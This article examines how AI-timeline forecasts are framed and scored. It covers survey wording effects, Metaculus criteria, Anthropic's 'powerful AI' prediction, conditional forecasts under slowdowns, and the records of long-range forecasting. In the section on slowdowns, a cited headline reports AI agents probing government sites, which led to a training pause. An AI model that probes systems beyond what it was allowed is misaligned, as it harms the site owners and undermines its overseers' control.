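AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, built experiments into its questionnaires to measure how much the wording matters. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes its October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, all of whom had published the year before at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. About 15% of the people contacted took part. In the peer-reviewed version of the paper, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates.

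One survey question concerned high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A randomly chosen half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimated the probability that HLMI would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years.

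Grace and colleagues found that the fixed-years group's forecasts reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 34 years and the fixed-probabilities group's after only 17, although people with consistent beliefs would give the same forecast to both wordings. Earlier surveys had found a gap in the same direction. The researchers don't know which wording produces more accurate forecasts, so they gave the two equal weight, which put their headline date for a 50% chance at 2047.

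A gap that large can decide how well a survey scores. Suppose, for simplicity, that each group's forecast implies a constant yearly chance of HLMI arriving. The fixed-probabilities group would then give HLMI about a 56% chance of arriving within 20 years, and the fixed-years group about 33%. If HLMI arrives by October 2043, their Brier scores would be 0.20 and 0.44. If it doesn't, they would be 0.31 and 0.11. Because the groups were assigned at random, they probably started with similar beliefs, so the difference in scores would reflect the questionnaire more than the researchers' judgement.

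Turning the answers into one curve also affects the date. The team fitted a smooth distribution to each person's three answers and then averaged the distributions. If two respondents each expect a constant yearly chance of a milestone arriving, with medians of 10 and 100 years, the average of their curves reaches 50% after 26 years, although the midpoint of their medians is 55. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and averaging require judgement. Some raw answers also needed repair, because 196 people in the 2023 survey gave at least one set in which the chance that a milestone had already arrived fell over time, which is impossible.

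### Every task and every occupation

Changing the event made a much bigger difference. The HLMI question was answered by 1,714 people, and another 774 said when they expected "full automation of labor", when machines could carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions were about what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

The 2023 respondents gave full automation of labor a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later than HLMI. A gap between the two has appeared since the first survey in the series. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the 352 researchers surveyed in 2016 gave full automation a 50% chance within 122 years. AI Impacts ran its newest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the analysis covered 1,580 researchers, and the gap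 was still 56 years.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

These answers are hard to reconcile. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and full automation should come no later than HLMI. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether respondents really expected people to have AI that is better than them at everything and leave it unused for several generations. Slow adoption should not explain the difference, because respondents were instructed to ignore it.

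Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several explanations. Some respondents may have ignored the instruction about adoption, or thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Before giving a date, the full automation group also estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made complete automation seem further away.

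Only the HLMI question also included the assumption that science would continue "without major negative disruption". A rough calculation suggests that this can't explain much of the gap, even if the other group expected a war or some other catastrophe to hold AI back. In the 2023 forecast, HLMI had a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, which puts it at about 30% by 2037 on a straight line. Full automation of labor had only a 10% chance by 2037. If the two events are really the same and disruption explains the whole difference, respondents must have thought that science had at most a one-in-three chance of getting through the next 14 years without a major disruption, and few people are that pessimistic.

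Random assignment can show that the wording changed the answer by decades, but because the two sets of questions differ in several ways, it can't show which difference was responsible. A future survey would have to test one change at a time, for example by adding the assumption about science to half of the full automation questionnaires.

Other surveys ask about different events. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), based on a 2019 survey, asked about machines that can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Machines that failed at one task in twenty would meet that definition but neither of the AI Impacts definitions.

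*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists framing effects among the main limitations of expert surveys. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that if seemingly unimportant changes in a question produce large changes in the response, even averaged answers may be a poor guide to what will happen. They cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked.

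Trends within one wording are more trustworthy than any single date. The HLMI question hardly changed between 2022 and 2023, yet the forecast date moved 13 years earlier. Even the longer of the two groups' forecasts in 2023, at 34 years, was shorter than the combined forecast of 37 years from the year before. Both dates moved earlier again in the newest survey, though its respondents answered almost two years before publication. Only about 10% of those invited replied, and Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds its sample.

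### Two lists of tests on Metaculus

Metaculus has tried to avoid these problems by listing specific tests that one AI system must pass. For its question on "weakly general AI", the system must pass four tests. It must pass a text-based Turing test of the kind formerly used for the Loebner Prize, and score at least 90% on a reading test that involves working out what ambiguous pronouns refer to. It must also match the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, and learn to explore all the rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play.

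The conditions in the question on the "first general AI system" are harder to meet. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and sound, with judges who are trying to expose it. It must also answer expert questions across many subjects, solve difficult programming problems at the first attempt and control a robot that assembles a complicated model car.

In late July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was August 2028 for the weaker system and October 2032 for the stronger one. Some of the four-year gap presumably comes from the requirement that the stronger system assemble a model car. An AI that could do every office job but couldn't assemble the car would leave the second question open. FRI's definition of AGI excludes occupations that are mainly physical, so the same AI might well satisfy it.

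Specific tests still need interpretation. The SAT item, for instance, requires that the system's training data include fewer than ten SAT exams. Developers train their models on a large part of the internet, so a model might get a perfect score and still fail the criterion on a strict reading. The judge has to choose between the question's literal wording and its purpose, so forecasters who expect a strict judge should name later dates than equally optimistic ones who expect a lenient judge.

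### "Powerful AI" by early 2027

Company forecasts are often much vaguer. In a blog post about its March 2025 recommendations to the White House, Anthropic wrote that it expected "powerful AI" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Ryan Greenblatt wrote a more exact version of this prediction, which Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published in late 2025.

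Greenblatt worked mainly from a longer description by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in which millions of copies of the AI work at 10 to 100 times human speed. He inferred that such AI could do virtually all AI research without human help, virtually all the remote work in scientific research at any given company in most of the relevant fields, and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. He read "early 2027" as the first third of the year or, charitably, the first half. On his reading, the prediction is clearly false if AI obviously can't do any of these things by the start of July 2027.

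This test is better at detecting failure than success. If AI had automated AI research by July 2027 but still couldn't do most office jobs, the prediction wouldn't be clearly false, but it would be hard to call it true. Greenblatt treats the automation of AI research as the minimum, partly because people inside the companies could judge it fairly easily. The other two items might take longer to settle, since an AI may need time to learn the background knowledge for each job.

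Greenblatt also had to work out how confident Anthropic was. The blog post said "we expect", but the recommendations said only that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In the essay Anthropic cited for the prediction, Amodei wrote that such AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Greenblatt settled on about 50% and compared it with his own estimate of 6%.

The choice affects what anyone can learn from the result. If powerful AI doesn't arrive in time, the evidence favours Greenblatt over a 50% forecast by 94 to 50, or about 1.9 to 1. Against a 25% forecast, which some of Anthropic's wording would support, it favours him by only 1.25 to 1. If powerful AI does arrive in time, the evidence favours the 50% forecast over his by about 8 to 1. Greenblatt warns against concluding too much from one failed prediction at 50%, though he thinks the people who made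 it should openly acknowledge the failure.

In mid-November 2026 the claim was still unresolved, but it looked less far-fetched than it had a year earlier. Greenblatt had expected AI to make engineers at AI companies about 1.75 times as fast by the end of 2026. He had also estimated that even making engineers ten times as fast might speed up overall AI progress by only about 70%. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report that the speed-up was already about that large. This suggests that Greenblatt's forecast for 2026 was too low, though the comparison is loose because METR's range is wide and AI may be helping with more than engineering.

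Anthropic would still need a great deal to happen in a few months. Responding to METR's report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much, according to Mother Jones. This suggests that the research still needs people. Greenblatt considers powerful AI more capable than a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), and Lifland and colleagues estimated in November that an SAR would arrive between February 2027 and mid-2028, depending on the method they used. Only the earliest of these estimates would leave much time before July.

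### Forecasts that a slowdown would void

Greenblatt's test makes no exception for a deliberate slowdown. If the whole industry stopped training new models tomorrow and powerful AI didn't arrive by July 2027, the prediction would be false. The AI Futures Project's forecasts do make an exception. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues described their forecasts as "conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible". In November they assumed "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Read literally, the August condition isn't met if a company pauses for a week, whereas the November condition would still be met and might also allow a much larger slowdown.

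The difference matters because some slowing has already happened. On 18 August, two days after the first of those forecasts, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 12 September, Amodei called for slower AI development and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed, according to smartmania.cz's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Later that month, OpenAI paused training again until it had better safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026).

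The November forecast came after all of this, so only further slowing could void it. But suppose no SAR exists at the end of 2027 and one company voluntarily paused for three months that year. If that company was well behind the leader, its pause may have delayed nothing. If it was the leader, three months is a large part of the nearly 14 months between the forecast of 10 November 2026 and the end of 2027, and reasonable people could disagree about whether the pause was "substantial". The HLMI question in the AI Impacts surveys has a similar problem, since a pause in AI research may or may not count as a "major negative disruption" to science.

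Conditions like these don't, in general, make a forecast unfalsifiable, though a critic could object that some company will always have slowed down a little and that the forecasters can always blame that. If a checker scores a forecast only when the condition holds, a proper scoring rule stays proper, meaning the forecaster gets the best expected score by stating her true probability that the milestone arrives given that nobody slows down.

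Applying the condition unevenly can inflate the success rate. Suppose there are 100 separate forecasts that a milestone will arrive by a given date if there is no slowdown. In 40 cases there is no slowdown, and the milestone arrives on time in 20 of them. In the other 60 there is a slowdown, and the milestone arrives on time in 18. If a checker voids all 60, the success rate is 50%. But forecasters are unlikely to disown a success, and the public will probably credit them with the 18 milestones that arrived despite a slowdown. If the checker voids only the 42 failures in that group, the success rate rises to 38 out of 58, or about 66%.

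Whether companies slow down can also depend on how fast AI is progressing. Suppose that fast and slow progress are equally likely. If progress is fast, an SAR will arrive in 2027 unless companies slow down, which they do 60% of the time because what they see in their laboratories alarms them. If progress is slow, no SAR arrives in 2027, and companies slow down only 10% of the time. The chance of an SAR in 2027 if no company ever held back is therefore 50%. But among the cases in which no slowdown takes place, an SAR arrives only about 31% of the time, because companies slow down in most of the fast cases. A forecaster who means the 50% figure will look overconfident if a checker scores her against the 31% figure.

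In the forecasters' defence, the condition can only excuse them when a milestone arrives late, because a slowdown can't make AI arrive sooner. In August, Lifland gave full automation of coding a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027, even if companies went as fast as they could. If it arrives in January 2027, that will count against him regardless of any pauses. The group's August model has already failed in this way, because it gave a very low probability to progress as fast as November's.

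That defence works well for long timelines but badly for short ones. A forecast of an SAR in 2027 fails mainly if 2027 ends without one, and the condition can excuse that failure. The forecasters could answer the charge by saying now how long a pause must last to count, which companies must pause, and who will judge. They could also publish an unconditional forecast. Someone who thinks a slowdown is 30% likely, and who gives an SAR in 2027 a 65% chance without a slowdown and 20% with one, should put the overall chance at about 52%. A checker could score that forecast at the end of 2027 whatever the companies had done.

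## What past forecasts show about accuracy at long range

Forecasts for the end of 2027 can't be scored for more than a year, but many older long-range forecasts have already passed their end dates. Grading them should, in principle, show how far ahead people can predict. Luke Muehlhauser tried this for the foundation Open Philanthropy and reported in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that it was difficult to learn much of value from past forecasts of ten years or more.

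### Why old forecasts are hard to score

Many old forecasts are too vague to score reliably. In 1964, forecasters predicted that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The internet grew steadily from the late 1960s, so the decade in which the prediction came true depends on whether "wide access" means access for thousands, millions or billions of people.

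Even precise forecasts can be hard to score when suitable records are lacking. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over at about 232 million by 2000. Researchers who tried to check it found two sources, but these disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

Even when it is clear which forecasts came true, they are hard to score because most past forecasters didn't say how confident they were. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they were 50% confident in each, but very overconfident if they were 90% confident. Scoring also depends on how hard the predictions were, and Muehlhauser rarely found a simple benchmark to compare them with, such as a poll of educated people from the same year. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known forecasting exercises had gone back to check the results,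 so the forecasters may have had little reason to try hard.

Open Philanthropy commissioned a new study, with a target of at least 400 old forecasts. The researchers treated every forecast as a prediction of the year in which something would first happen. This let them measure errors in years, but it produced some strange results. A 1975 forecast listed the antennas that deep-space stations in California, Spain and Australia would have in 1985. The researchers marked it wrong by 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972. The method also makes no sense for a forecast that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000, because that forecast doesn't predict an event. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the study.

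### Twenty-five years of world politics

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, avoided most of these problems by asking forecasters for probabilities on defined events and waiting to see whether the events happened. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 with horizons of 5, 10 and 25 years.

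Thirteen people made forecasts in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated the chance that each of 21 possible nuclear powers would openly declare that it had nuclear weapons, backed by at least one verified test. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about border changes and secessions. Across the two years, 15 of the forecasters specialized in nuclear weapons, and nine of the 1997 group specialized in border disputes or secession.

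The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. The "base rate" column shows the score for forecasting the same probability in every case, equal to the share of cases that actually changed. Nobody could have known that share in advance.

| Topic and range | Specialists | Other forecasters | Base rate | Always "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
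| Nuclear status, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

Accuracy fell with range on both nuclear and border questions, but forecasters still beat the simple benchmarks after 25 years. The nuclear specialists did best. On average, they gave a 72% chance to the countries that went on to declare themselves nuclear powers within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for the other forecasters. Border specialists did no better than other forecasters, and errors on border questions grew about two and a half times as fast as errors on nuclear ones.

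The nuclear result is less solid than it looks, because only three countries changed status. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that the specialists' advantage would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times, but they treated 126 pairs of scores as independent evidence. Those pairs come from 42 questions about countries, each scored at three overlapping ranges, and most of the countries appear in both years, so Pakistan's tests alone count as a "yes" five times.

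The researchers also chose topics that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance of success. They warn against drawing sweeping conclusions from such a small and selective set of questions. But the forecasters spent only about a minute on each country, and might have done better with more time.

It is hard to know how much of this carries over to AI. A specialist in 1997 could see which countries had weapons programmes and knew how other countries had built the bomb. AGI forecasters have no earlier cases to learn from. Their task may be more like the border questions, where specialists' extensive knowledge didn't improve their forecasts.

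Tetlock's earlier work is often cited for the claim that expert accuracy declines towards chance within about five years. Muehlhauser reexamined the data in Tetlock's 2005 book and found a smaller decline than he had expected. For forecasts of one or two years, the experts' probabilities differed from what happened by about 15 percentage points on average. For longer forecasts, mostly of three to five years, the gap was about 16 points. The experts predicted about 16% of the variation in outcomes for the shorter forecasts and about 13% for the longer ones. These figures are weak evidence about any decline after five years, since only a few ten-year forecasts had come due by then.

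### Records that seem to improve with range

In some public records, people appear to be better at predicting the distant future than the near future. Across about 47,500 predictions from PredictionBook, a website where hobbyists record forecasts, the average Brier score was 0.162 for predictions less than a year ahead and 0.140 for those more than five years ahead.

The likely reason is that people ask different questions about different periods. If forecasters give a 10% chance to unlikely events many years away, and 10% of them happen, their average Brier score will be 0.09. If they give a 40% chance to less certain events next month, and 40% of them happen, it will be 0.24. The forecasters are just as good in both cases, but the second set of questions is harder. On any single question, accuracy probably does fall as forecasts look further ahead. Across 798 resolved questions on Metaculus,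 it fell slightly, with Brier scores rising from 0.151 for forecasts made less than a year before the answer to about 0.17 for longer ranges.

On both sites, events happened less often than people had predicted, and the error grew with range. A rough correction fitted to PredictionBook forecasts of more than five years would lower a stated 50% to about 32%, and 80% to about 58%. The same discount would make AI timelines longer, but it may not apply to them. Only 1,369 of the predictions were made that far ahead, and they covered every kind of subject. Recent forecasts of AI progress have often underestimated it.

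### "Always 20 years away"

Sceptics of AI timelines say that AGI is always 20 years away, meaning that each generation of forecasters puts it about that far ahead and the predicted date moves back as time passes. A perfectly consistent forecaster could say "20 years" every year, so this pattern doesn't by itself show that the forecasts are worthless. Ben, the invented forecaster with a median of 20 years, expects the same risk of arrival every year, so his median stays 20 years away until the milestone arrives, even if ten years pass first.

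A long wait does count against Ben's model, though. Under his model, the milestone has a one-in-eight chance of not being reached within 60 years. Sixty years without it would therefore be eight times as likely under a model that ruled out an arrival in that period as under Ben's.

The number of people who made failed predictions adds much less evidence. If fifty people had said in 1970 that AGI would arrive by 1990, all fifty would have been wrong for the same reason, so treating them as fifty separate failures would count one fact about AI fifty times.

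The AI Impacts surveys don't fit the claim either, because their respondents haven't kept giving the same number of years. Their date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 45 years away in 2016 but only about 18 years away in December 2024. That moved the date from 2061 to 2042, whereas a constant 45 years would have moved it to 2069. The surveys might still be badly wrong about HLMI.

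None of those dates has passed, so anyone scoring a survey now has to use nearer milestones and guess how respondents would have spread their probability between the dates in the questionnaire. Suppose respondents give each of 30 milestones a 30% chance of arriving within ten years, and someone checks them after three years.

If the yearly risk is constant, each milestone has about a 10% chance of arriving in the first three years, so about three of the 30 should have arrived. If the risk starts at zero and rises steadily, the chance is about 3%, and about one should have arrived. If two have arrived, the first assumption implies that the respondents expected faster progress than occurred, and the second implies that they expected slower progress. The result would depend on the checker's choice of curve, which the respondents never saw.

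### Forecasts of AI one year ahead

One-year forecasts of AI progress have recently produced some clear results. In late 2024, the publication AI Digest invited people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. The research organisation Epoch AI helped analyse the 421 responses.

The survey's starting figures changed in December 2024, when OpenAI announced o3, a much stronger model. The table gives both the old and new figures where the difference was large.

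| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting figure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 = strong human solution) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
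| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecasts for the benchmarks were fairly good. Two were almost exactly right, one was too high and two were too low. However, the accuracy of the FrontierMath forecasts depended partly on when they were made. Before o3 was announced, the median forecast was about 30% below the eventual score, and afterwards it was about 10% above it. Anyone comparing two forecasters on that question would need to know whether each answered before or after the announcement.

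Revenue was the biggest surprise. Part of the error came from the survey itself, because its starting figure used an August number for OpenAI. The true figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents said they expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling $6.4 billion would have given $19.2 billion, still far too low. Respondents could also give 80% confidence ranges, and only 58% of those for revenue contained the answer.

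Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of its models' danger in four areas. The median forecast was 60% for a higher rating in cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average Brier score for those forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for forecasting 50% every time. OpenAI dropped the fourth area, persuasion, from its framework during the year, so that question has no answer.

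Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, came third in the survey. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she reported that she had overestimated almost every benchmark and greatly underestimated revenue, which she had forecast at about $17 billion. She had expected people to usually make the opposite mistake, underestimating benchmarks and overestimating how useful AI would be in practice. She came third despite such a large error, which shows that many other forecasters were surprised too.

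In January 2026, Cotra made new predictions for the end of the year. She gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do each of five tasks by then, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. If her probabilities were right, AI should on average be able to do five of the ten tasks by 31 December.

On 13 August, Planned Obsolescence (2026) checked a list of easier and harder tasks for AI. AI had clearly achieved two of the easier ones by finishing a Pokémon video game and solving the hardest problem at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Planned Obsolescence judged that AI could probably also make a simple story-based game. Among the harder tasks, AI was still far from organising a wedding for 100 guests.

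Cotra's harder mathematics task was to write a paper good enough for a top journal. AI systems had solved more than a dozen open research questions, but several people told her that AI couldn't explain its results well enough to write the paper. She had mostly been thinking of the mathematics when she made the prediction, so she considered it beaten "in spirit". A strict judge could disagree, and one such ruling noticeably changes the score on a list of ten predictions.

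Overall, Cotra judged that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. That may overstate the surprise, since AI can complete a task on the list early, but a task can't count as failed until the end of December. She also noted that she had chosen easily specified tasks, which tend to be easier for AI. Even so, by early March, her prediction that METR's 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year already seemed much too low to her.

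### Forecasts of AI three years ahead

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament looked further ahead and covered more subjects. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 superforecasters and 89 experts to predict threats to humanity and related developments. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers.

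Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities they had given to what happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions across many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

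The experts did better on all four. If each group is treated as one forecaster and the four results as independent, the evidence favours the experts by about 65 to 1. But the results aren't independent, because they all depend heavily on how fast language models improved. If that one fact explains all of them, the evidence is about as strong as a single typical result from the table, or a little under 3 to 1. The right ratio is probably between the two, but four results are too few to determine where.

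Climate technology progressed more slowly than forecast. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Direct air capture removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts therefore expected more progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The AI experts may have understood their field better than the superforecasters did, or experts may tend to be optimistic about their own technology and AI happened to move fast. Results from two fields can't show which explanation is right.

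Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were about equally accurate. Both did much better than the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly, which suits such formulas. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but not enough to show an advantage over extending the trend.

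### Using near-term accuracy to judge long-range beliefs

Nobody can directly test whether success over one to three years shows whose forecasts for the next few decades to trust, because no forecast of AGI several decades ahead has reached its end date under modern scoring. Researchers can only check whether people with good near-term records tend to share a particular long-range view.

So far, forecasters' accuracy on resolved questions has shown little relation to their long-range forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's accuracy on 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If all 169 participants were included, a measured correlation of zero would still be compatible with a true one of up to about 0.15 in either direction. A strong link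 therefore looks unlikely, although 38 questions give only a rough measure of anyone's skill, which makes any real link look weaker. The comparison also concerned risks rather than arrival dates, and two people can agree on when AGI will arrive while disagreeing about how dangerous it will be.

The AI Digest survey compared respondents' accuracy with their timelines. Those who expected HLMI by 2030 averaged −0.014 on the benchmark questions, and those who expected it later averaged 0.059, where higher is better. The difference is tiny on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2, and one at least as large would arise by chance about 39% of the time.

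But few of the respondents had very long timelines. AI Digest recruited mainly through social media and its own newsletter. Half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040, so most of the "later" group expected it in the 2030s. The result therefore shows little about people who expect HLMI in 2070.

Tetlock's 1997 forecasters also estimated the chance that somebody would use nuclear weapons in combat within 25, 50 and 100 years. The specialists in nuclear proliferation, who turned out to be the better forecasters, gave an average of 11% for 25 years, compared with 18% for the others. The averages were 29% and 30% for 50 years, and 40% and 42% for 100 years. Knowing which group had the better record therefore barely helps in estimating the risk by 2097, because the two groups gave nearly the same answer.

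The specialists' better record on nuclear war also depended on a single outcome, because they gave it a lower probability than the others did and no nuclear war happened. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if one had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the specialists would have done worse, with an average Brier score of 0.85 on those questions against the others' 0.73. AI forecasters face the same problem if they build up good records by predicting each year that nothing drastic will happen.

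Near-term questions can also fail to test what forecasters disagree about. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. A crucial disagreement between them is how strongly benchmark progress indicates progress towards AGI. If two such forecasters both expect AI to score 80% on a benchmark next year, and it does, the result won't help determine whose AGI forecast is better, and neither will more questions on which they agree.

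Questions about AI's effects in the world test the disagreement over timelines more directly than questions about benchmark scores. RE-Bench consists of tidy research problems with quick feedback, whereas researchers at AI companies work with millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. Someone who expects high scores but slow automation would learn more from METR's measurement of how much AI has sped up work at Anthropic than from another RE-Bench result. The revenue figures suggest that AI became useful faster than most survey respondents expected, but they are harder to interpret because a company can sell a lot of software that is nowhere near AGI.

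Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. A group of experts gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, while a group made up mostly of superforecasters gave 0.12%. Together, the two groups looked for questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their minds the most. Neither group moved much towards the other during the study, although the answers to those questions may still change their views.

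Such evidence can be very lopsided. Another of the tournament's questions was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1.

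## Grading forecasts before their end date

Forecasters will learn almost nothing from the question about Bostrom until he makes the statement or 2030 ends. A detailed scenario can be checked much sooner. *AI 2027* has AI taking over AI research during 2027, but it also gives figures for 2025, including benchmark scores, revenue and computing power. Once 2025 was over, anyone could compare those figures with events. Judging a forecast by its intermediate claims before its end date is interim grading.

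Graders have reached different verdicts on *AI 2027*. In October 2025, a reader judged that AI was about one month behind the scenario. In February 2026, its authors estimated that progress was at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. In November, they concluded that AI was speeding up its own development five months ahead of schedule. The verdicts differ partly because of events and partly because the graders measured different things.

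### The pace multiplier

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) describes a simple method. Forecasters write a concrete scenario of how they think the future will go. Later, they check whether events are roughly following it and estimate how fast reality is moving compared with the scenario. They then speed up or slow down the rest of their forecast by a similar amount.

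The pace multiplier is the speed of real progress divided by the speed the scenario predicted. A multiplier of 1 means progress is on schedule, and 0.5 means it is half as fast as predicted.

One of the indicators was SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. The scenario predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, a gain of 13 percentage points. The best score counted was 74.5%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, a gain of 2.5 points. If scores rise in a straight line, the multiplier is 2.5 divided by 13, or about 0.19.

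Checking the forecast at a later date changes the result. The best score at the end of 2025 was about 81%, a gain of 9 points in the nine months after publication, or 1 point a month. If "mid-2025" means the end of August, the scenario predicted a gain of 13 points in five months, or 2.6 a month, so the multiplier is about 0.38. If "mid-2025" means the end of June, the multiplier is about 0.23.

The assumption that scores rise in a straight line is also doubtful. The last problems on a benchmark are often the hardest, so scores tend to rise more slowly as they approach 100%. A ten-point gap near the top could take a few months to close, or much longer.

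METR's 80% time horizon for coding grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central trajectory from the model behind the scenario. It grew only 0.66 times as fast as the line on the graph the authors originally shared, but that graph contained an error. The model is better evidence of what the authors believed, but a strict grader would use the line they published.

The speed-up that AI gives to research on AI software was also behind schedule, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate for early 2025. Their new estimate for the end of that year was therefore similar to their old estimate for the beginning. The multiplier here reflects a mistake about the starting point more than slow progress afterwards.

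The financial predictions had mixed results. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation was $500 billion in October 2025, a level the leading companies in the scenario had reached in June.

### Averaging the indicators

Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power. Averaging within each category and then across categories gave multipliers between 0.58 and 0.66. Weighting every prediction equally gave a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84.

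Suppose, for example, that all seven predictions about computing power are on schedule and the other eight, spread across three other categories, are running at half speed. Averaging the 15 predictions gives about 0.73, but averaging the four category averages gives about 0.63.

The paper converts a multiplier into a date by dividing the scenario's timescale by it. The scenario's takeoff, the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence, runs through 2027, beginning about 21 months after publication and ending about 33 months after. At 65% of the predicted pace, it would begin after about 32 months and end after about 51.

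| Way of averaging | Multiplier | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest category average | 0.58 | April 2028 | End of 2029 |
| Authors' overall figure | 0.65 | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Mean of all predictions | 0.75 | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| Median of all predictions | 0.84 | May 2027 | July 2028 |

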